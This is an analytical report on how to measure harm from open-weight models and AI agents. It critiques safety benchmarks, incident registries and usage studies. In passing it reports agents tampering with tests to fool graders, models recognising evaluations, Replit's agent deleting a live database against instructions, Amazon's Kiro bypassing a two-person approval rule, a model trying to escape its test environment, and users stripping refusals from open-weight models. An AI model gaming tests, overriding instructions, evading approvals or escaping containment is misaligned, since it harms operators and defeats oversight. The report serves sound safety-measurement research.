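The American models, all closed, ran with the filters that their developers provide to the public. The Chinese models, all open, ran without added filters, as they would for someone hosting them privately. This comparison is sensible for a company deciding whether to run GLM-5.2 itself or pay for Claude, but it can't show whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully, because filtering and openness differed along with nationality. Gray Swan's tracker is a reason not to attribute the gap to nationality, since Nvidia's American model did worse on prompt injection than Moonshot's Chinese one.

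Differences in capability also complicate the comparison. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in developing an attack on a browser component. GLM-5.2 never refused these tasks, but it scored 21%, about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 (38%) and GPT-5.5 (41%) with their filters off. That gap may not last long, as CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference models for safeguards, had hacking skills similar to GLM-5.2's, so an analyst could compare those two with little difference in capability.

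### Altered weights and outer safeguards

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its refusals intact and therefore describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

How well a safety test predicts harm from an open-weight model depends on who is using the model. Suppose the model complies with 10% of malicious requests when tested as released and 95% after someone removes its refusals. If 40% of malicious requests go to altered copies, the overall compliance rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 95% = 44%, more than four times the test result. An ordinary company has no reason to remove the refusals, so the test is a better guide to the risk that someone hijacks the company's model. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that companies hosting an open-weight model want to know it has "reasonable alignment built in" by default.

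Testing a closed model without its provider's filters can make the product look worse than it is. Conley and Chang tested models without the filters and instructions that a finished product might add. The effect of such safeguards varies widely, so no single correction would turn results from bare models into estimates for products. In the graphical-interface tests of Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%, while OpenAI reported a hundredfold drop inside ChatGPT.

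### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes agents that tamper with the automated tests checking their work and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. It also cites an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation.

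If models differ in how often they recognise tests, the comparison can come out backwards. Here is a hypothetical case:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tests recognised | 90% | 20% |
| Failure rate when it recognises a test | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate otherwise | 10% | 5% |
| Measured failure rate | 1.9% | 4.2% |

Model A looks more than twice as safe in the test but fails twice as often in real use, if neither model misclassifies real work as a test. More capable models may well be better at detecting tests, so test results would favour the leading closed models. Tests could also overstate reward hacking, if a model treats a loophole in an obviously artificial task as part of the puzzle but would not exploit a similar one at work.

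### Failures without an attacker

Many tests of agents include an attacker, but agents can do serious damage without one. Kumar and colleagues checked the coverage of InjecAgent, a prompt injection benchmark with 1,054 test cases, against the incidents in their registry. They divide those incidents among 12 "surfaces", or kinds of system, and InjecAgent's cases correspond to only three:

| Surface | Test cases |
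| --- | --- |
| Enterprise assistants | 434 |
| Browser agents | 434 |
| Coding agents | 186 |
| The other nine surfaces | 0 |

All 1,054 InjecAgent cases involve an attacker. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, such as agents running destructive commands or publishing something without being told to, and 87 of them harmed a real party. A model could therefore pass every InjecAgent case and still be prone to such failures.

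The audit covers only one benchmark, and Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents. Their registry is also not a random sample of incidents, so covering three of the 12 surfaces doesn't mean covering a quarter of the harm. But the benchmark has no cases without an attacker, regardless of how they collected incidents.

They suggest testing for these failures by varying an agent's workload, permissions and opportunities to recover from mistakes, without adding malicious instructions. Gray Swan's reward-hacking scenarios already cover one kind of failure that needs no attacker, which is cheating on a task. But a model that rarely cheats may still delete a live database.

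## Do open-weight models cause severe harm more often?

Nobody has measured whether open-weight models cause severe harm more often than closed models of similar capability. The clearest sign that they do comes from synthetic child abuse imagery, which people now most often make with altered open-weight image models. For cybercrime and most other harms, researchers have no usable count of the harms and no measure of how much people use the models.

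### The case on each side

People who expect open-weight models to cause more harm usually start by pointing out that users can remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a malicious user can delete code that blocks harmful requests, or train the model further until it stops refusing them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Most users don't need the skill to do this, because they can download a version that someone else has altered. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models that one popular method had stripped of their ability to refuse, up from about 600 in 2024.

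The developer also can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Sites like Hugging Face can remove a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but determined users can find another copy.

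Tse and colleagues add two ways open weights could lead to more accidents. Training a model further on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its safeguards. A flaw in a popular model carries over to the products that other companies build on it, and those companies may never install a fix.

The other side points out that open-weight models are less capable. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The model did well on structured cybersecurity tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were released one to two months earlier. A gap like this matters for attacks that only the best models can carry out, but probably much less for scams or fake nude images, which older models can already produce.

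Open-weight models also help defenders, who can run them on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities or respond to an attack. A base rate of harm doesn't include the attacks defenders prevent this way, so a class of models with a high rate could still do more good than harm overall.

Some of the most serious known incidents involved closed models, including the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet, but their count doesn't adjust for how much people use OpenAI's products. The break-ins are also hard to use in a comparison, because they happened during the developers' own tests and so don't belong in a rate per customer session. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release amplifies, because they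 see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse.

### A scan of exposed machines

In the largest field study of open-weight models, researchers counted machines and did not measure harms. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which scans the internet, to find computers where Ollama was open to requests from the whole internet. Ollama is a popular program for using language models on one's own hardware. It normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but a user can open it to the internet by changing one setting.

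SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. At least 201 of them, about one in 870, ran standard "uncensored" prompts, which tell the model to ignore its safeguards. The count is a minimum because the researchers could see only the prompts that a host revealed when they contacted it.

The percentage of hosts that are uncensored depends on which hosts we count. The 201 uncensored hosts are 0.1% of all hosts seen in the study. But about 36% of all hosts appeared only once, while a core of roughly 23,000 regularly active hosts produced three-quarters of all sightings. If all 201 uncensored hosts belonged to that core, they would make up 0.9% of it.

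*Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a Reuters story reprinted by LexisNexis, reports that the researchers could read the system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's behavior, for roughly a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of these could enable harmful activity. This category is much broader than the 201 hosts, since a prompt can be useful to a scammer without mentioning safeguards.

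The 7.5% applies only to the visible prompts. The share across all the models could be anywhere from 0.25 × 7.5% = 1.9%, if none of the hidden prompts were harmful, to 77%, if all of them were. It is presumably much closer to 1.9%, but the scan can't show how close.

These hosts are also a poor sample of open-weight use. The scan missed everyone who kept Ollama's default setting or used other software, every company that kept its models behind a firewall, and the commercial services that host open-weight models for customers. The machines it found mostly ran small or medium-sized models, often compressed to fit on ordinary hardware, and the most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. The large, recent models that governments worry about were probably rare among them.

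This could bias the results in either direction. A careful criminal would keep a model off the public internet, so the scan could understate misuse. But exposed machines attract criminals, who can use them at the owner's expense, so misuse could be more common there than on private machines.

A suspicious prompt also doesn't show that the model caused harm. The owner of an uncensored model might be writing a crime novel, testing security software or tired of refusals. And a stranger might be using a host with an ordinary prompt to write phishing emails. SentinelLABS describes ways attackers could use these machines, but it doesn't report a count of victims.

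Some of the danger comes from careless security and has little to do with open weights. Nearly half of the hosts advertised that their models could use tools, and SentinelLABS considers tool use without a login the most severe risk it found. A stranger could ask such a model to summarise a company's private files, for example. But a stranger could do the same through an exposed server that passed requests to a closed model. An analyst would have to separate the effect of open weights from that of careless security to estimate it.

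The OECD's incident monitor then added an entry about the scan, *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026). According to the entry's AI-written summary, hackers are using thousands of these models to commit crimes. The Reuters story mostly said that hackers could do this, although one of the researchers told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal". A count of OECD entries about open-weight models would therefore include a study that identified no particular victim.

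### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Deepfakes (fake images, recordings or videos of real people) offer a longer record. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* analysed 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, from March 2017 to September 2025. The researchers estimated how much people used deepfake tools by counting the GitHub stars (public bookmarks) on eight open-source projects, including DeepFaceLab and FaceFusion. They halved each star's weight every 24 months to allow for tools going out of date.

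The researchers then fitted a model of how many incidents to expect each month:

expected incidents = star index × a factor for time and for Google searches for "deepfake"

excess risk = ln(observed incidents / expected incidents)

An algorithm that looked for changes in the average excess found a lasting rise in March 2022. For the next 43 months, the excess averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its average for the whole period. The researchers concluded that deepfakes had moved permanently from a dormant phase to an "endemic" one.

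The date is less certain than it sounds, because it moves when the researchers change the settings:

| Version of the analysis | Start of the main rise |
| --- | --- |
| Main version, three periods | March 2022 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Separate check with the original 24 months | September 2021 |
| Five periods instead of three | January 2023 |

The paper links the rise to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But the rise could have started at any point in a 16-month period, so its timing is weak evidence for any particular cause.

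The version with five periods also casts doubt on whether the change was permanent. From February 2025, excess risk fell back almost to its average, even though incidents reached their highest level, 13.2 a month. Stars had grown so much that the model predicted about that many. The researchers say they can't tell whether the risk returned to normal or the star index grew faster than the incidents.

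"Excess risk" shows whether a month was above or below a fitted curve, but it is also easy to misread as a rate of harm. The curve is the model's time factor and is fitted to the same incidents, so it absorbs much of any long-term rise in the rate of harm. If that rate doubled smoothly every year, excess risk could stay close to zero throughout.

A more basic problem is that the star index can't grow more than tenfold, because the researchers rescaled it to run from 10 to 100. Incidents rose from about 0.2 a month before mid-2020 to 13.2 a month in 2025, a 66-fold increase. Even if the use of deepfake tools had also grown 66-fold, so that the true rate had not changed, dividing by this index would make the rate look at least 6.6 times higher. The paper reports suggestive evidence that the rate of incidents is accelerating, but the rescaling could account for some or all of the apparent acceleration.

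Stars would be a doubtful measure on any scale. Someone can copy the code once and use it to run a website that sells fake nude images to thousands of people, without adding a star. Many programmers star projects they never run. The comparison is also uneven because the eight projects are all open-source, while the incidents presumably include some involving commercial tools.

The paper uses the same data to conclude that early action by platforms worked, because excess risk fell sharply after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. But the comparison covers only the three months before and after the change, when the database was adding 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so the result probably depends on one or two incidents.

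Reports of deepfakes have increased enormously, and faster than the star index. The researchers say these results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk adjusted for use, and the proxy can't support much more than that. The analysis can't show whether open tools cause more harm per use than closed ones, because it includes no closed tools.

### Tracing a harm to a model

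Comparing open-weight and closed models requires knowing which model was involved in each harm. Richards and colleagues found that 9.4% of 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database have no identified developer or deployer. Around 80% of those, or about 72 incidents, involve deepfakes. The database held roughly 300 deepfake incidents several months later, so perhaps a quarter or more of deepfake incidents have no identified developer or deployer.

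The remaining 90.6% is an upper limit on the share of incidents with a named model, and the real share is probably much lower. Many reports identify only a company or the person who used the tool. A company's name often doesn't show whether the model was open-weight, since OpenAI and Google release both open-weight and closed models.

Some of the untraced cases are severe, but they can't be counted as harm from either open-weight or closed models. AI Incident Database's *Unnamed deepfake technology developers* lists the case of a man in Quebec who was sentenced to more than three years in prison for making synthetic child abuse imagery. AI Incident Database's *Unknown image generator developers* includes a case at a Louisiana middle school, where apparently AI-generated nude images of students circulated on social media. The school expelled one of the students shown in the images, who had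 gotten into a fight after they appeared on a school bus.

The result can change when some harms can't be traced to a model. Suppose that people use open-weight and closed models equally, and that 100 severe harms occur. Investigators trace 20 to open-weight models and 40 to closed ones, and can't trace the other 40. The rate ratio of open-weight to closed models would be 20 / 80 = 0.25 if all the untraced harms came from closed models, and 60 / 40 = 1.5 if they all came from open-weight models. Leaving out the untraced harms gives 0.5, which is probably too low, because harms from closed models are easier to trace.

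Researchers are working on better ways to trace models. Developers can hide marks in the weights, and other methods are meant to detect whether one model descends from another. But Bengio and colleagues say that making the marks survive later changes to the model is an unsolved problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models as a research need.

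Some harms involve both open-weight and closed models. An attacker can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in a similar closed one, then exploit those weaknesses to get the closed model's help with a crime. Whoever records the harm would probably list only the closed model, although the open one made the attack easier.

The strongest evidence connecting open-weight models to a severe harm concerns child abuse imagery. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which cites work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material.

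The finding that offenders prefer open-weight models is plausible, because people who make illegal images need a model that doesn't refuse and have good reason to avoid a company that keeps logs. But a finding about which tools offenders choose doesn't measure how many images or victims there are per million uses of an open-weight model.

In one named cybercrime case with real victims, attackers targeted South Korean banks with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. SentinelLABS notes that providers of closed models have also reported criminals and state-backed groups using their services for spam, phishing, disinformation and hacking. These reports cover misuse that the providers detected, some of which may have failed or done little damage. Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-enabled crime remain limited, so a ratio of open-model cases to closed-model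 cases would not be meaningful.

### Closed models of equal capability

The fairest way to judge the effect of release would be to compare open-weight models with equally capable closed ones. Finding those closed models is difficult because open-weight models vary so much. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. A small model that runs on a laptop and a large one that runs on a rack of servers need to be compared with different closed models.

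The largest open-weight models can usually be matched with a comparable closed model. For example, Kimi 2.5 could be compared with a closed model from some months earlier with similar hacking skills. The small models that are most common in the SentinelLABS scan are harder to match, because closed models with similar abilities may be several years old and no longer on sale.

The comparison also depends on which version of an open-weight model is matched with a closed model. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could make it do after further training, and a closed model by what it does as deployed. That is sensible when deciding whether to release a model, because a developer has to plan for the worst case. In a comparison of past harm, it would match open-weight models with closed models that are more capable than the open-weight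 versions ordinary users run.

Models need to be matched on their developers' precautions as well as on capability, because some developers now take much more care than others. Z.ai first let selected security organisations test GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Other developers filter dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later. A single harm ratio for all open-weight models would average these models with ones whose developers took neither precaution.

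### The same weights on monitored hosts

Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to them. Comparing harm from these services with harm from private use of the same weights removes differences in capability, but it measures only the effect of private use.

Hosts have data that isn't available when people run models privately. They could count sessions and blocked requests, and work with customers to find out which failures caused serious damage. Tse and colleagues suggest inferring what people do with downloaded copies of a model from abuse on comparable closed services and from monitoring of publicly hosted versions.

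Using misuse rates on monitored hosts to estimate rates on private machines is least reliable for deliberate misuse, because criminals can choose where to run a model. Suppose people attempt 100 serious crimes with a model in a year, and that it has 50 million sessions on monitored hosts and 50 million on private machines. If the criminals didn't care where they ran it, each setting would have about one attempt per million sessions. If 90 of the attempts took place on private machines, the rate would be 0.2 per million on the hosts and 1.8 per million on private machines. Applying the hosts' rate to private use would then underestimate the private rate by a factor of nine.

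Data from hosted models should be a better guide to accidents than to deliberate misuse. A company that runs a model privately because it has sensitive data isn't trying to cause harm. Its model will presumably make much the same mistakes as a hosted copy, though some may do more damage.

### What the shares imply

A rate ratio doesn't require total numbers of harms or sessions. If open-weight models account for a share h of severe harms and a share e of use, then

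rate ratio = [h / (1 − h)] / [e / (1 − e)]

All the figures in this table are hypothetical:

| Open-weight share of severe harms | Ratio if they have 10% of use | Ratio if they have 30% of use | Ratio if they have 50% of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 80% | 36 | 9.3 | 4 |

For child abuse imagery, the ratio is probably above 1 and could be very high. If open-weight models produce more than half of this material but no more than half of all AI-generated images, the ratio exceeds 1. But a high ratio would not measure marginal risk, which is how much abuse these models add beyond what would have happened without them.

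For cybercrime, fraud and accidents, we can't even say which row or column applies. Both groups have serious cases on record, but we don't know what share of use is open-weight, and the untraced cases could raise or lower the ratio. The findings so far are compatible with a ratio of 0.5 or 5, so they aren't evidence that the two groups are equally dangerous.

The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about open-weight models than about closed ones. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The provider of a closed model that has caused no known catastrophe knows how many sessions it has served, so it could use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the model's catastrophe rate. This can't be done for an open-weight model because nobody knows how many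 sessions it has run.

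## Do AI agents cause severe harm more often?

AI agents have deleted live databases and taken a cloud service offline, but nobody has measured whether they do such damage more often than chatbots or human employees. In the Agent Incident Registry, the share of records involving harm rises steeply with autonomy, but almost entirely because of how the records became public. Studies of agent use count tool calls or downloads but not harms, so they don't give a rate of harm either.

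### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source for the registry, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations and news stories. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needs a source the team could retrieve and a quotation from it that establishes the event. They set aside 52 leads that did not meet this requirement.

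A record in the registry can cover one deleted database or a campaign with thousands of victims. It counts as realised harm if a real party suffered any real consequence, a threshold low enough to include a research demonstration that ran code on 16 people's machines without their consent. The sources gave the size of financial losses too rarely for Kumar and colleagues to analyse it, so the registry can't separate severe harm from the rest.

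In 380 records the AI system itself acted. In most of the others, someone attacked it or a person acted on what it wrote. The main results use the 336 of these 380 records that involve generative AI, which leaves out physical systems such as robots. Of the 336, 81 involved realised harm, or 24%. The share varies greatly with the autonomy that the system showed in the event:

| Autonomy | Records | With realised harm | Share |
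| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | 83 | 7 | 8% |
| Needs approval | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 | 54% |

An assistant acts while helping with a user's request. A system in the second row asks a person to confirm important actions. Replit's coding agent, which deleted a company's live database in July 2025 despite instructions to change nothing, is semi-autonomous because a user gave it the task but did not approve each command. One fully autonomous system was a bot that chose text and posted it online without anyone checking it first.

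### Why the shares are not a risk gradient

Each share in the table is the number of harmful records divided by the number of all records, many of which describe tests. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations of attacks on fully autonomous agents, the share in the last row would fall from 54% to 20%, even though the agents had caused no less harm. The table therefore doesn't show that fully autonomous agents are more than six times as dangerous as assistants, although their share is more than six times as high.

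The records reach the registry by four routes. Two of them are attacks seen in real use and failures that happened without an attacker, and these usually become public because somebody suffered. The other two are flaws that researchers report to a vendor and demonstrations that researchers publish, which usually become public before anybody has suffered. The mix of routes differs sharply with autonomy:

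| Autonomy | Attacks and failures | Harmful | Reported flaws and demonstrations | Harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | 7 | 6 | 76 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 2 | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Semi-autonomous | 52 | 40 | 117 | 0 |
| Fully autonomous | 33 | 30 | 26 | 2 |

Attacks and failures make up 8%, 8%, 31% and 56% of the records in the four rows, close to the shares with realised harm (8%, 8%, 24% and 54%). Among attacks and failures alone, the share with realised harm is 86% for assistants, 77% for semi-autonomous agents and 91% for fully autonomous agents.

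Standardising for route gives much the same answer. When Kumar and colleagues took all 487 records and gave every autonomy level the same mix of routes, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. The same method gives 23%, 28%, 22% and 32% for the 336 records. The figure for systems that need approval is based on only two attacks and failures, so it could easily be far off.

Even the standardised shares are not rates of harm, because the registry does not record use. It has 32 records of harm for fully autonomous agents and 7 for assistants, a ratio of 4.6. If people used assistants ten times as much as fully autonomous agents, the ratio of recorded harm per unit of use would be 46. If fully autonomous agents had ten times the use, which is conceivable if use is counted in actions, since some agents run all day, the ratio would be 0.46. Either figure would still need correcting for unequal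 reporting.

The systems in the four rows also aren't matched. An assistant that summarises email and an agent that runs a company's servers do different work for different people, often with different models. The registry lacks the information to match them, since tool access is unknown for all 487 records and the sources for 390 of them don't report how the safeguards performed.

How the registry assigns autonomy could add to the gradient. The level depends on what the system did in the event, not what its maker advertised. An agent that got around its approval step and then caused damage would presumably count as more autonomous than its owner intended, which would move a harmful case out of the second row.

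The rows also don't compare agents with ordinary chatbots, because every record must involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. This requirement excludes most purely conversational failures. The "assistant" row, for example, includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a user's email.

### How much depends on a few sources

The overall share of 24% depends on which sources are included. Embrace The Red, an independent security research site, is the largest source, with 75 of the 336 records. None of those records involved realised harm, so excluding them raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources leaves 67 harmful records out of 166, or 40%.

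The ten largest sources therefore contributed 170 records, of which 14 (8%) involved realised harm. These sources include prolific researchers who publish flaws before anyone exploits them. Neither 24% nor 40% is the correct figure for agents in use. If a few of those researchers had published less, agents would have looked more harmful in the registry.

A separate collection of incidents has similar limits. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository and kept 695 failures that arose between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They sorted these failures into 12 types and two levels of autonomy, based on whether a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions. All 12 types occurred at both levels.

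They had hoped to use finer categories, but incident reports rarely record details such as whether the agent needed approval. Their definition of an agent is also much broader than most, and includes Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a journalist in 2023 that it loved him.

The search also missed some cases. A check of 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, all 2,775 would include about 230, so the 695 are probably about three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases. This estimate excludes harms that neither database recorded.

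### What is known about use

Some of the best data on how people supervise agents comes from a February 2026 Anthropic study of 998,481 tool calls. Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible and 73% as having a human involved in some way. When staff checked a sample, Claude was nearly always correct that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The true share of calls with a human involved is therefore probably below 73%, and at least a quarter had nobody overseeing them.

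The number of irreversible actions taken with no human involved matters most for severe harm, but it can't be calculated from the two percentages. The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls, and humans could have overseen all of them or none.

In the study, Claude also scored tool calls for risk from 1 to 10, estimating how much damage an action could do if it went wrong. The scores don't show whether anything did go wrong. The riskiest group of actions, which involved hiding code that steals access keys, averaged 6.0, though many of these were probably tests.

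The study has no count of harms, so it can't be used to calculate a harm rate. Dividing the registry's 81 harmful records by the million tool calls wouldn't produce one either, because the calls are a sample of one company's traffic and the records cover many companies over several years.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied a wider range of products in *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). It examined 177,436 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers publish these tools in packages called MCP servers. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending money, grew from 27% to 65% of downloads. Most of the rest only read or analyse information.

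Use grew even faster. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, reports that downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million in about a year, a 175-fold increase. The number of MCP servers that can make payments rose from 46 to more than 1,200. If severe harms from agents had risen a hundredfold over that year, the rate per download would still have fallen.

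But downloads are as poor a measure of exposure for tools as they are for open-weight models. Stein could find download figures for only 3,854 of 19,388 servers, and those figures leave out tools that agents use over the internet without installing anything. Stein also warns that downloads may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out. The figures therefore don't show that 65% of what agents do is action.

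Both studies mostly describe programming. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and software and other IT tools accounted for 90% of the downloads. Even with a reliable count of harms, the resulting rate would be a poor guide to how often agents that move money or handle patients' records cause harm.

### From 44 incidents to tens of thousands

The number of agent incidents depends greatly on what counts as one. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention, whether or not they caused harm. Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests, where it found more than 100 solutions that it considered cheating but included only the most interesting. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, three from an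 OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

The list also grows slowly. The total was still 44 when METR responded to July's break-in, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Mills (2026) reported in Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which a model had taken a step that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The cases include failed attempts to get past safeguards and tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behavior. Most are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

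Even a low failure rate can produce totals this large, because developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If 4% of 500,000 runs went wrong in some way, there would be 20,000 cases. In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its closed environment in 1.5% of runs, but the task couldn't be solved any other way.

Other counts fall in between. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level in tens of millions of runs.

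| What is counted | Number |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's internal alerts at the highest severity, over five months | 0 |
| Selected cases of agents acting against their users' intentions | 44 |
| Incidents at OpenAI showing a "loss of control", according to California | 80 |
| Registry records in which a generative system's action caused realised harm | 81 |
| All registry records, including demonstrations | 487 |
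| OpenAI's internal alerts at moderate severity, over five months | About 1,000 |
| Problematic steps under review | Tens of thousands |

These counts cover different companies and periods, so the threshold explains only part of the differences between them. OpenAI's alerts show the threshold's effect most clearly, because the runs are the same and only the severity level changes.

Unequal reporting thresholds would distort a comparison between agents and people, as they did with Waymo's raw crash reports. AI developers now search their logs for every time an agent tried to exceed its permissions, but few employers would write a report each time an employee tried to open a restricted folder.

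### A comparison that would answer the question

A good study would give the same tasks to the same model under different settings, and to people working without AI:

| Group | Who carries out the task | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | An employee, using the model's suggestions | The employee |
| Agent with approval | The agent | An employee, before each important action |
| Agent alone | The agent | Nobody until the task is finished |
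| No AI | An employee | The company's usual checks |

Comparing "advice only" with "agent with approval" shows the effect of letting the model use tools. The difference between the two agent groups shows the effect of requiring approval. A company deciding whether to hand work to an agent would want to compare the agent groups with "no AI".

Wang and colleagues conclude that the same model on the same task can fail in different ways depending on how much it does between checks, so data about the model alone isn't enough to answer the question. The groups being compared must also use the same software around the model. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because this software doesn't show it all the error messages. If only one group had that fault, its effect would look like an effect of autonomy.

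The company should assign tasks to the groups at random. Otherwise, unsupervised agents will tend to have harder tasks, which would make them look more dangerous, and more experienced users, which would probably make them look safer. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, but only 67% for complex ones. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%.

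Some employees will get tired of approving actions and turn approval off. Their tasks should stay in the approval group for the main analysis. Moving them would undo the random assignment, since people are probably most likely to turn approval off during long tasks.

Whether agents cause severe harm more often can depend on whether harms are counted per completed task or per assigned task. Suppose each group is assigned 100,000 tasks. The advice-only group completes 40,000 and causes 8 severe harms, while the agent alone completes 90,000 and causes 18. Both cause 0.2 severe harms per thousand completed tasks, but the agent causes 2.25 times as many per assigned task. The study should report both figures. Random assignment makes only the assigned tasks comparable, and the 40,000 tasks that the advice-only group completed may have been the easier ones.

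Comparing harms per hour would be misleading, because an agent that works ten times as fast as a person would look ten times as dangerous even if it caused harm equally often per task.

Agents and employees should be judged by the same written definition of severe harm, such as data loss that takes more than a day to repair. Automatically comparing the company's systems before and after each task would reveal damage even if nobody admitted to it. The people who grade the damage shouldn't know whether an agent or an employee caused it.

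The human group needs the same tasks, permissions and level of scrutiny as the others.

The actions that employees reject in the approval group offer a second way to measure the effect of approval. Graders can judge whether each one would have caused severe harm. If the agent proposed 50 severely harmful actions in a year and employees stopped 40, approval prevented about four-fifths of the harm. This estimate assumes that the agent would have proposed the same actions without supervision. It could well be too high, because an agent working alone might have noticed some of its mistakes before acting.

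If the approval group caused one severe harm per 10,000 tasks and the agent alone caused two, a reliable comparison would require roughly 233,000 tasks in each group, which would produce about 70 harms in total. That is too many tasks for a typical company, but a large provider could manage it by randomly varying the default approval setting across its customers, with their consent.

The study would have to run the riskiest tasks on copies of live systems, because an agent working on the real ones could, for example, destroy a hospital's only copy of its records. The agent might behave differently if it noticed it was working on a copy. A provider that changes a default setting for some other reason could instead compare outcomes before and after the change, using a control group.

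Existing incident reports can't replace such a study. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping activity logs and details of the system and its tools so that investigators can work out what caused an incident. A comparison needs the same records for ordinary sessions, because the rate of harm can't be calculated without them. The reporting rules Matias and Zhang propose, based on autonomy and tool use, would help count harms but wouldn't provide records of ordinary sessions.

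### What can be said about agents now

Agents can harm people who have never used them. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Kiro took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

Agents probably delete data more often per session than chatbots do, because a chatbot can't delete anything unless someone follows its advice. But the registry has 36 records of a person acting on what an AI system wrote, and 31 of them involved realised harm. Taking away a model's tools therefore wouldn't remove all the danger, and it might make little difference to harms such as bad medical advice.

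Agents could be more or less dangerous per completed task than the same model giving advice. We also can't tell how much human approval helps. Only two of the registry's 81 harmful cases involved a system that needed approval, which might mean that approval works well or that few people used such systems. The comparison with human workers is even less certain, because companies rarely publish how often their staff delete a database by mistake.
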